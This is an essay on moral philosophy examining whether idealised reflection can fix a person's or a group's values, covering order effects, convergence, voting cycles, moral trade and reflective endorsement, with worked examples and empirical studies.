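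One of Carlsmith's examples shows how hard this is. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. She now thinks of this as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. It might help to ask whether the same method could persuade people of anything. If a pattern of pixels could do that, we would have good reason to distrust it. But the novel works because of what it says, so this test doesn't count against it. The test may also rule out too much, since children become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few people would call that brainwashing.

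Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether reading the novel is part of the right procedure.

**Full information settles too little.** If the facts favour any procedure, the best candidate is full information, because people who know everything have nothing more to learn from the world and so no reason to put off deciding. The woman would therefore read the novel, along with every other book. But if knowing some of the facts doesn't determine what she should want for its own sake, knowing the rest won't either, and she will still have to resolve the conflicts among her wants. She could look for a reflective equilibrium between her principles and her particular judgements, but she would need to know how much weight to give a simple principle that clashes with a firm intuition. Scientists can favour simple theories if simple theories tend to be true, but a subjectivist has no independent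 truth about value against which to test simple principles. Adding conditions such as calmness doesn't help, because the facts don't determine why calm judgements should count for more than heated ones.

**The person's present attitudes could select the procedure.** The woman doesn't want to read the novel, so her procedure excludes it. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else. Similarly, telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule doesn't help. The approach also gives special authority to one kind of attitude. If a man wants his co-worker to suffer but wishes he didn't, he has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the one about desires should win. The worst fault is that a person's choice of procedure can't be mistaken. Someone who would like to fix all their opinions now and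 never learn anything that might disturb them would, on this view, be using the right procedure. Yet people criticise their own methods. If the woman's favourite way of reflecting led her to conclude that she should abandon her children, she would doubt the method.

**The idealised person's attitudes could select the procedure.** Her present choice could then be wrong, because she might choose differently if she were wiser. But defining "wiser" requires an idealising procedure, which is what her attitudes were supposed to select. Requiring that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it rules out few procedures, because even brainwashing can leave people grateful for it.

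One could mix these methods, for example by giving the woman all the facts and then letting her present attitudes settle whatever remains. This is a sensible compromise, but Carlsmith would ask why we should choose that mixture over another, and why the attitudes she had before learning the facts should determine how she responds to them.

### Why the order matters

Even people who agree on a procedure may get different results from it if they take the steps in a different order. This is path dependence, and a small invented case shows how it works. Nadia will meet three ideas during her life, and each of them will appeal to her:

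- **Equality:** a stranger's welfare matters as much as her son's.
- **Priority:** she should always spend her money on whatever matters most.
- **Lessons:** she should pay for her son's violin lessons.

The money for the lessons would do much more good for a sick stranger, so she can consistently hold any two of her three commitments, but not all three. If she keeps equality and priority, she has to give up the lessons. She can keep equality and the lessons if she needn't always spend her money on what matters most. She can keep priority and the lessons if her son matters more than a stranger.

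Nadia accepts each idea as she meets it, unless it clashes with what she has already accepted. She therefore always rejects the last one she meets, and the six possible orders lead to three different sets of values.

| Order in which she meets the ideas | What she ends up believing |
|---|---|
| Equality, priority, lessons | Strangers matter as much as her son, so she gives the money away |
| Priority, equality, lessons | The same |
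| Equality, lessons, priority | Strangers matter equally, but she may still pay for the lessons |
| Lessons, equality, priority | The same |
| Priority, lessons, equality | Her son matters more, so she should pay for the lessons |
| Lessons, priority, equality | The same |

In every row she has heard the same ideas, knows the same facts and ends up consistent. More information wouldn't help, because she isn't missing any. More ideas could make the problem worse by adding possible results. If she met ten commitments and could keep any nine but not all ten, she could meet them in 3,628,800 orders and end up with any of ten results.

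Her rule is crude, and she could do better by waiting until she had met all three ideas and then dropping the one she found least convincing. The order would then not matter unless it had affected how convincing she found each idea.

### What order does to philosophers

Moral philosophers might seem best able to resist this sort of influence. Until the early 2010s, most experiments on intuitions about philosophical cases tested people without philosophical training, so philosophers could reply that the results didn't apply to experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence and describes how researchers then began to test it.

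Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Their larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

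Both studies used versions of the trolley problem. In the 2015 study, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone stops it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Instead of Push, some participants saw a Drop case, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

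Of those who saw Push, 24 percent rated the two actions as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when Push came first. Most of the change was in how they judged Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Philosophers and the others showed order effects of about the same size.

Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialising reduced the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

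Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to reflect. They made this group wait at least 15 seconds before each question and told them to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case. The group took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case, twice as long as the other participants, but their order effects were no smaller.

The study also supports Velleman's objection to Brandt, since wording mattered as much as order. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", and others how many would "die". On the first such scenario they saw, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble with the "saved" wording and 79 percent with the "die" wording. People might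 take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would excuse the difference. But the same wording had a weaker effect when it came second, after the opposite wording, and this explanation doesn't predict that.

The evidence on whether the order of cases affects general principles is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among those who saw Push first, 46 percent did. The 2015 study didn't replicate this difference, with figures of 59 and 62 percent. Perhaps the order of cases affects philosophers' judgements about those cases more than it affects principles they have defended for years.

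A minute or two at a screen is also a poor substitute for a year of thought, and these participants had no chance to see both orders and notice the difference. But defenders of idealising should worry that the influence of order may not be a simple failure of reasoning. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker may feel that consistency requires them to condemn the switch, just as Nadia rejects whatever clashes with what she already believes. That is a respectable way to reason, but it gives a different answer to people who started from the other case.

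### Checking the checks

Nadia could try to correct for order by having a wiser version of herself review her conclusions. But the reviewer also has to consider things in some order, and might need a reviewer of her own. Carlsmith describes a procedure in which ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and take a step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking, and the exercise feels to him like a game of naming the largest number.

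People face a similar problem whenever they check their work, and they usually solve it by stopping when another check isn't worth the trouble. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 100 units, an unchecked answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and each round of checking halves that chance but takes effort worth 4 units. The first round is worth 10 units and the second 5, but the third is worth only 2.5, so it makes sense to stop after two.

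That calculation requires a chance of being wrong, and only people who use the procedure as evidence can assign one before choosing the procedure. For them, the answer is already right or wrong, and they can estimate how often checks of this kind help. The constitutive theorist has to choose the procedure before there is any fact about whether its output is mistaken. A limited budget is a reason to stop thinking, but it doesn't show that the conclusions people reach when the money runs out determine what is good for them.

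In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli treats higher-level uncertainty as one of three serious worries about handling moral uncertainty like uncertainty about ordinary facts. People who are unsure what they ought to do can also be unsure how to decide under that uncertainty. Value realists face this problem too, though they can at least say that some way of deciding is more likely to lead to the truth, even if nobody knows which.

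The theorist might define the right answer as the one that further checking would eventually leave unchanged, but this works only if such an answer exists. A person's verdict might keep switching each time they doubled the length of the reflection, in which case no stopping point would be better than the next.

### Living without a final procedure

The mildest response is to tolerate some vagueness, as torekp did in comparing well-being to baldness. Carlsmith grants that asking for precise definitions is easy and often unproductive. Tolerating vagueness is reasonable when the candidate procedures differ only in unusual cases. But Nadia's three sets of values differ on whether her son matters more than a stranger, which is not a borderline case.

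A better response is to rule out what nearly all the acceptable procedures reject. Carlsmith doubts that many idealised versions of him would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those things mistakes without knowing which version has the most authority. None of Nadia's final selves would spend the lesson money on fireworks, so she can rule that out too.

This is more useful for ruling things out than for building a complete set of values. If one Nadia from each of the six orders voted on the three ideas separately, each idea would pass by four votes to two. They would then have adopted equality, priority and lessons together, which is the one combination that all six reject. If they voted on complete sets of values instead, the sets would tie with two votes each. Someone also has to decide which procedures are acceptable. A blow to the head is easy to exclude,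 but excluding the egoist novel already requires a judgement about values.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposes taking small steps. People who are cold, tired or fighting off disaster can trust a rested and safe version of themselves to decide on the next improvement. Each version has to approve only of the next, so nobody needs to consult a vastly enhanced self like Carlsmith's "galaxy Joe". The reader admits that the hard choices between procedures soon return, once the obvious improvements have been made, and that even early steps can shift the balance between conflicting desires.

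Small steps can also add up. Suppose each step leaves 99 percent of a person's values alone, and every value is equally likely to change at each step. After 100 steps, only about 37 percent of the original values would be untouched. Each version of the person may have approved of the next step, but the original person might be horrified by the final version. She could ask to approve every step herself, but she would then have to judge changes she can't yet understand.

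How far to take reflection also depends on how settled a person's values are. Someone who has no idea what to think about future generations has little to lose by trusting a long process of reflection. But someone who is already sure that cruelty is wrong could lose that conviction, which is a more serious risk if the process could easily have reached a different conclusion. They might reasonably choose a cautious procedure that fills the gaps in their views without changing their firmest convictions.

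Carlsmith ends up treating the matter partly as a decision rather than a discovery. He gives the example of a man who believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information. One day the man gets full information and asks what he should do. By his own rule, he should do whatever he would do, so he tries to predict that. But he would try to do what he should, which brings him back to his original question. He already has all the facts, but he still has to choose, and until he does there may be nothing for him to predict.

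On this view, idealised selves are advisers. Carlsmith imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and watch anyone, and he trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He would still listen if the ghost copied itself and built a civilisation, but with less confidence as its ideas became stranger. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every procedure led to it.

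This removes the demand for a final procedure, but it weakens one of the main attractions of idealised accounts, which is that they allow people to be wrong about what is good for them. If the friend may reject any adviser, an alcoholic may too, and it is hard to say what he has got wrong. Carlsmith accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible, and says he hasn't worked out how they can avoid being arbitrary. He adds that they differ from picking one of two identical tins of soup, because the person choosing isn't indifferent. The view seems most plausible for choices that remain after ordinary mistakes have been corrected. Nadia can be wrong about what the lessons cost, or about how much a stranger would gain from the money. Once she knows all that and has seen where each order leads, it may simply be up to her which idea to give up.

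A group has a harder time taking this advice, because it can't decide anything without a way of deciding.

### An agenda, a set of rules and two treatments

Suppose a citizens' assembly has finished deliberating about a vacant site. A third of the members prefer a park to housing and housing to a clinic. Another third prefer housing, then the clinic, then the park, and the rest prefer the clinic, then the park, then housing. In a vote between two options, the park beats housing, housing beats the clinic, and the clinic beats the park, each by two to one. If the chair holds a vote on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option comes last will win. The result therefore depends on the agenda, even though every member is informed and consistent. Voting on the agenda first doesn't help, because members who can see what each agenda leads to will rank the agendas by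 their outcomes, and the majority preferences will form the same cycle.

People in a long reflection would need decision rules before they could choose those rules together. Imagine three countries, one with 60 million people and two with 20 million each. If they start with one vote per country, the two small countries can outvote any proposal to count people instead, and if they start with one vote per person, the large country can outvote any proposal to count countries. Either rule could last for the whole reflection without anyone having shown that it was better, and it would affect every later decision about what humanity values. The countries could instead start by requiring both a majority of countries and a majority of people, but that is also a choice, and it favours the existing arrangement.

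With enhancement, one person can face the same problem. A man is considering two treatments, one that would make him care more about strangers and one that would make him more devoted to his family. He is drawn to both, but after either one he would no longer want the other, so whichever he takes first will decide what he goes on to value. If the treatments are temporary, he can try one, let it wear off and try the other before committing. This is much better than guessing, but, as in Sobel's serial model, he will begin the second trial with memories of the first.

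## Whether reflection would produce agreement

Convergence occurs when people with different starting values arrive at the same values through reflection. If everyone converged, nobody would need an agenda for the vacant site or a voting rule for the three countries. The choice of procedure would also matter much less, because all the reasonable procedures would lead to the same result.

### Reasons to expect it

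In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith makes the strongest claim, that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. He counts people as fully rational if they have no false beliefs, know everything relevant and have made their desires coherent. He needs convergence because he thinks a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position. If one fully rational person would want to keep a promise and another in the same position wouldn't, then on Smith's account neither has a reason in the ordinary sense, and moral talk rests on a mistake.

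Smith draws his evidence from how people argue about morality. They offer each other considerations, expect them to have some force, and sometimes end up agreeing. Where disagreements persist, he thinks there is often an explanation consistent with his claim, for example that one side took its views from a religious authority instead of thinking them through.

Many moral disputes also rest on factual ones. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. Better evidence could settle that dispute, and AI might be good at supplying it. Nobody has measured what share of moral disputes are like this, but if most are, people's final aims may already be closer than they look.

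History gives some encouragement too. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and come to accept democracy and the equality of women. Even dictatorships now usually pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

### What present agreement is worth

The main case against convergence is in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They ask whether most people with power would, under good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. To meet their bar, a future has to be at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and they think very few possible futures are. The argument is also meant for people who aren't value realists. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) says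 that anyone who doubts there is a correct moral view can usually substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

People with very different outlooks all want health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for nearly every aim, so people who agree on them may still disagree once the easy improvements have been made. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure is good for people, and another thinks that what is good for people is getting what they want. Both would like to cure malaria. But if they could redesign human life completely, the first might choose a state of uniform bliss in which nobody has many wants left, and the second might find that almost worthless.

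Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they end up far apart. In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk in which each view wanders independently. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection makes that distance ten times as large.

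The model shows what could happen if nothing pulls the views together. Suppose that views move along a line, and that each year of reflection shifts a view by a random amount, typically 1 unit. After 10,000 years, two views that started together will typically be about 141 units apart. Now suppose that each year good arguments also close a tenth of the gap between each view and the best-supported position. The two views will then typically be only about 3 units apart, however long people go on reflecting. How far apart views end up therefore depends heavily on whether such a pull exists, and we can't infer that from the fact that people have reflected very little so far.

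The spread of liberal values may not show that reflection leads people to agree, since MacAskill and Moorhouse give three other possible explanations. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win the big wars. They may instead suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely. People with modern values will also naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction.

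Values may not be converging. The essay cites a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on questions such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't vetted the paper.

Past progress may also have depended on the ability of people who suffer an injustice to protest, strike and revolt, as Anderson's account of abolition shows they can. The questions that remain concern beings that can't do this, such as chickens and people who don't exist yet. Engineers might also one day design digital minds that never complain about how they are treated.

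### With a moral truth and without one

If value realism is true, reflection may well pull people towards agreement, because the arguments for the correct view could be better than the arguments for its rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely in that case, but they worry that people wouldn't act on the truth, which might be very strange. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right has to motivate a person. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight.

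A realist can reply that people will care more about doing good as they get richer. Say that a person with money to spend values x units spent on herself and y units spent on others at

> 10 × ln(x) + y

She does best by spending the first 10 units on herself and everything after that on others. With 20 units she gives away half, and with 1,000 units she gives away 99 percent. Forethought's essay accepts that wealth may lead people to give away a larger share, but notes that some selfish wants never run out. Someone might value two galaxies, or two shrines to himself, twice as much as one. Billionaires aren't an encouraging precedent either. The essay estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what their wealth could earn.

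Smith replies instead that it is irrational to be unmoved by one's own moral beliefs, so fully rational people would be moved by what they learned. This protects his claim about fully rational people, but it doesn't make anyone else more likely to act on what those people would want.

If subjectivism is true, the gap between what is good and what people care about is smaller, but it is harder to see why different people would end up with the same values. They would if there were one correct idealising procedure, but people are usually drawn to subjectivism because they doubt that such objective standards exist. If everyone instead reflects in whatever way they prefer, they may not choose similar procedures or get similar results.

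MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which brains or machines would produce those experiences most efficiently. The best experiences may be ones nobody has ever had. If the two pick slightly different experiences to fill the universe with, each may think the other has wasted nearly all of it.

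One could argue that reflection should lead people to the same experiences, because human nature draws them all to pleasure and repels them from pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that many people value things they find unpleasant, such as intense exercise and sad films. These examples show that what attracts people can differ from what they value, but not that people who had reflected for long enough would disagree about sad films.

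A better reply is to require less agreement. Human nature may be too weak to make everyone choose the same ideal experience, but still strong enough to make nearly everyone reject torture and want children to have enough to eat. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unlikely that humans would generally converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to one very narrow target would probably come from the arguments or the experiences themselves, so it would affect other minds too. That reasoning is much weaker for a wider target, because similar starting points could be enough to bring humans to it. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* makes the related point that society will probably miss a narrow target even if it aims at it, so it may do better to work on moving reliably from wherever it is to somewhere better.

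Reflective people might also come to care about each other getting what they want, even if they want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison seems too harsh, because wishing people well doesn't require staying close to them. But people who wished each other well would still have to decide what to do when they couldn't all get what they want.

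### Three trustees who have finished reflecting

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo run a foundation and have to give all its money to one cause. They have reflected for as long as they like and agree on all the facts.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | poverty | animals | art |
| Ben | animals | art | poverty |
| Cleo | art | poverty | animals |

These rankings produce the same cycle as the vote on the vacant site. Whichever cause the trustees fund, two of the three trustees would rather have funded the same alternative. So no option is best under a theory that identifies the group's good with what most of its reflective members would prefer.

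Cycles need not be common. If each trustee were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18, would produce a cycle. Under the same assumption, cycles become more likely with more voters and more options. But real preferences tend to cluster, and several researchers have argued that cycles are rare in practice.

Voting on reasons leads to a different problem. Suppose the trustees agree that if shrimp matter at all, reforming shrimp farms would relieve more suffering than anything else they could fund. Each trustee will support the reforms only if they think both that shrimp matter for their own sake and that the money should go wherever it relieves the most suffering.

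| | Do shrimp matter? | Should the money go where it relieves the most suffering? | Fund shrimp farm reform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the trustees vote on the reasons and do what these imply, they will fund the reform, although two of the three oppose it. If they vote only on the reform, they will reject it but have no set of reasons they can give as a group. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view.

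More reflection won't help, because the trustees have already finished reflecting. They have to make a value judgement about whether it matters more that the foundation has coherent reasons or that it does what most of its trustees want.

### Agreeing on what the options are

Unanimity would end the trustees' cycle, but List points out that a group can avoid cycles without it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting can't produce a cycle if people's preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

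*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of coal, gas and wind. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between, so the three can be placed on a line with gas in the middle. Someone who cares mostly about cost ranks them coal, gas, wind, and someone who cares mostly about the environment ranks them the other way round. Both rankings fit the line, but the ranking coal, wind, gas doesn't, because gas is closer to coal than wind is. When everyone's ranking fits the line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

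With three options, the one in the middle of the line can't be anyone's last choice. Each of the trustees' three causes is somebody's last choice, so no line fits all their rankings. If Cleo ranked the causes art, animals, poverty, the trustees' rankings would fit a line from poverty to animals to art, and animals would win even though the trustees would still have three different first choices.

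List and colleagues expected deliberation to have this effect. People who talk an issue through may notice that it is mainly about one thing, such as cost against cleanliness, and place the options accordingly, without agreeing on which is best. To test this, they looked at how people ranked the options on thirteen issues before and after nine deliberative polls. The issues included electricity policy in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. If n people take part, and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit a single line, then

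> S = m / n

For the three trustees, S is 2/3, which is the lowest it can be with three options and no ties.

On average, S rose by 0.101, so the share of participants who fitted a common line grew by about 10 percentage points after deliberation. S rose by 0.141 on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 0.116 on the three that had received a moderate amount, but fell by 0.006 on the three most prominent issues. The largest rise was in New Haven, on whether towns should share property-tax revenue, where S went from 0.515 to 0.803. Participants who scored well on factual questions afterwards showed an average rise of 0.147, compared with 0.052 for the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise.

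On List and colleagues' scale, where 1 means that everyone has the same favourite, average agreement on a first choice fell slightly, by 0.046. It rose on only four of the thirteen issues. Participants did agree more about how the options related to each other.

The cause of the change is fairly clear in New Haven, where half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. Each half's fit on tax sharing rose mostly around the time it discussed that issue. The other polls allow only a before-and-after comparison. Deliberation also wasn't needed to break a cycle, because on all thirteen issues at least one option already beat or tied with every other before the discussion began.

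The results are least encouraging for final aims. In three of the Texas polls, people also ranked broad goals for the electricity system, such as low cost, a clean environment and meeting everyone's basic needs. On average, only about 42 percent of their rankings fitted a common line even after deliberation. This is partly because two of these polls offered five goals, and five options are harder to fit to a line than three. But such goals also have no natural order, as List and colleagues note, and neither do poverty, animals and art.

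### Trading

If the trustees could split the money, they wouldn't have to rank the causes together. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) considers trades that are possible only because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has persuaded the other.

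MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the distant future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a small minority want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy humanity can reach. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that partial agreement combined with trade is a more realistic route to a very good future than convergence.

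The deal works because one side is easy to satisfy. If both sides want every galaxy, but for different uses, they may not do much better than dividing the galaxies between them. Views that look similar can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

Many people seem willing to trade in principle. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 for a cause on their side of politics and meeting someone with $100 for the other side. A friend suggests that they give the money to a charity they both like, such as a children's hospital, instead. In the version about political parties, 86 percent accepted, compared with 73 percent in the version about abortion. No real money was at stake, and people with stronger views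 were less willing to accept.

Pelc's model of the deal helps explain the reluctance. Let γ be how much each person values a dollar to their own side, which is also how much they mind a dollar to the other side. Let α be how much they value a dollar to the charity. If each gives $100 to their own side, the donations cancel out and each gets 0. If both give the money to the charity, each gets 200α. But someone who cheats while the other person keeps the deal gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is greater than α. In this model, stronger political feelings increase the temptation to cheat but don't change the value of a deal that both people keep. This fits another of Pelc's results, that credibility was people's main practical concern, particularly among those with strong views.

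MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that very advanced AI could make contracts impossible to break. But a contract doesn't show what each side would have done without it. *Counterfactual Trust* describes a neighbour who says he is about to build an extension that will block your view of the sea. If he really wants the extension, but less than you want the view, paying him to drop it leaves you both better off. If he made up the plan to get your money, he is extorting you, and you may not be able to tell the difference.

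Threats can be very dangerous in a bargain between moral views. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which carrying out threats uses 1 percent of all resources and the rest goes to good things. If bad things count as much as equally large good things, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98 percent of what it could have been. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, which is slightly worse than nothing.

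Even without threats, the outcome of a trade depends on what each side would have without a deal. Suppose two groups each want as many as possible of 100 galaxies, and each would end up with 10 if they fought. A standard bargaining solution, due to John Nash, gives each group its 10 plus half of the 80 gained by agreeing, so each gets 50. If one group could hold 60 in a fight while the other kept 10, the stronger group would get 75 and the weaker 25. The division changes even though both groups have the same values and have reflected just as well as before. Anyone who thinks the second division is unfair must have a view about what the groups were entitled to before bargaining.

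Those who own nothing can't trade at all. Paul's deal helps animals only because Victoria cares about them and has money.

### Seats in a parliament

A moral parliament gives moral views seats instead of leaving each side with whatever power it has. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it for a single person who is unsure which moral view is right. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. It resembles crazy88's parliament of idealised selves, but a group could also use it.

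Suppose view A has 60 of the 100 seats and view B has 40, and there are two decisions to make. A's delegates value getting their way on the first decision at 10 and on the second at 1, while B's delegates value them at 1 and 10. Under majority voting, A wins both decisions and B gets nothing. One proposal is to settle each vote by a lottery in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without a deal, A can then expect 60 percent of 11, or 6.6, and B can expect 4.4. If they agree that A decides the first question and B the second, each gets 10, so the prospect of a lottery gives the majority a reason to bargain.

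Because the lottery fixes what happens if the delegates can't agree, what matters is how many seats each view has, rather than which side would win a fight. For one person, the seats represent how likely she thinks each view is to be correct. A group has no single set of probabilities, so it must allocate seats on some other basis. If 90 people hold view A and 10 hold view B, giving each person one seat splits the parliament 90 to 10, while giving each view equal seats splits it 50 to 50. Under the second rule, if the 90 then divide over some small point and count as two views, A's side gets two-thirds of the seats.

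It is also unclear how to compare the stakes. The example measured A's 10 and B's 10 on the same scale. If B's delegates say their issue is worth a million, the others need some way to tell whether the issue is really more important or just measured on a larger scale.

### Votes under agreed rules

Voting is simpler, and a group can agree on the rules before it knows what the votes will be about. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that agreeing on the rules may be easier before people have reflected, because nobody yet knows which values they will end up with. Someone who might end up in a minority has a reason to want minorities protected.

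Without such protection, a majority can ban things that it doesn't care about but that a minority values highly. Forethought's essay gives psychedelic drugs as a present-day example. In the galaxies case, a majority happy with the Milky Way could vote to leave the rest of the universe empty, which would barely benefit them but would be an enormous loss to the minority. Trade would avoid this, and a parliament might too, because both take account of how much each side cares.

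How much this matters depends on what the vote is for. Someone who uses reflection as evidence can treat votes as separate attempts to find the right answer. If Ada, Ben and Cleo each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. It then makes sense to give better judges more weight, but not to let people trade votes. On the constitutive use, if what is good for each trustee depends on their own reflected preferences, there may be no shared answer for the majority to get right. The vote then decides who gets what they want, so it seems fairer to count people equally, or to give more weight to those who care most.

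Under any of these rules, somebody has to decide who gets a vote. Usually only adult citizens do, which leaves out children, foreigners, animals and people who haven't been born. Giving future people proxies would transform most decisions about the distant future, because there could be vastly more of them than of us. We would also have to decide whether to count people who will exist only if the vote goes a certain way.

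A defender of reflection could hope for convergence on the rules for making collective decisions. People who disagree about nearly everything else might still agree that each person should have one vote and that minorities need some protection. This is more plausible than Smith's claim because it requires much less agreement. But some moral disagreements are about whose interests count. After his reflection, Ben thinks that shrimp matter for their own sake, so he has a reason to reject any rule that gives their interests no weight. Cleo thinks they don't matter, so she will see a proxy vote for shrimp as an extra vote for Ben.

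## Whether approving of a change afterwards justifies it

After their reflection, Ben thinks that shrimp matter and Cleo thinks that they don't. Each may also be pleased with the reflection that led them there, and sorry that the other went wrong. Approving of one's own desire or value after thinking about it is called reflective endorsement. Many philosophers have used it to identify the values that really belong to a person. But people whose values have just changed will judge the change by their new values.

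### Two grateful patients

Suppose a clinic offers two safe and permanent treatments. One makes people ambitious, so that they work long hours on things they hope will outlast them and feel they used to be half asleep. The other makes people easygoing, so that they want good company and quiet evenings and remember their old striving as a kind of illness. All the patients know exactly what the clinic did to them.

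| | Opinion of the ambition treatment | Opinion of the ease treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the ambition treatment | glad they had it | sorry for those who had it |
| Patients who had the ease treatment | sorry for those who had it | glad they had it |

These opinions can't rank the treatments, since patients approve of their own treatment and pity those who had a different one. Counting patients doesn't help. If the clinic makes 900 people ambitious and 100 easygoing, nine in ten will favour ambition, but swapping the numbers would reverse the result. Asking how strongly people approve doesn't help either, because ambitious people may feel everything more intensely, including gratitude.

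Both treatments are self-ratifying procedures, meaning that people who have gone through them approve of them. A procedure can pass this test easily, because people who come to think that one thing matters above all will usually be glad of whatever led them to think so. Not everyone would be, since a man might be appalled to learn that a hypnotist had tricked him into valuing honesty above all else. Approval after a change may therefore show only that the treatment worked, although regret is a useful warning.

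Someone who thinks later approval is what makes a change good could say that ambition is good for the ambitious patients and ease is good for the easygoing ones. This is consistent but doesn't help a person in the waiting room choose. It also implies that a treatment that made people love counting blades of grass would be good for them if it also made them grateful for it.

### Where endorsement gets its authority

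Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks a force other than his own moves him. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy with it, and would try to restore it if it faded. Both men take the drug because they are physically addicted, but only the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own.

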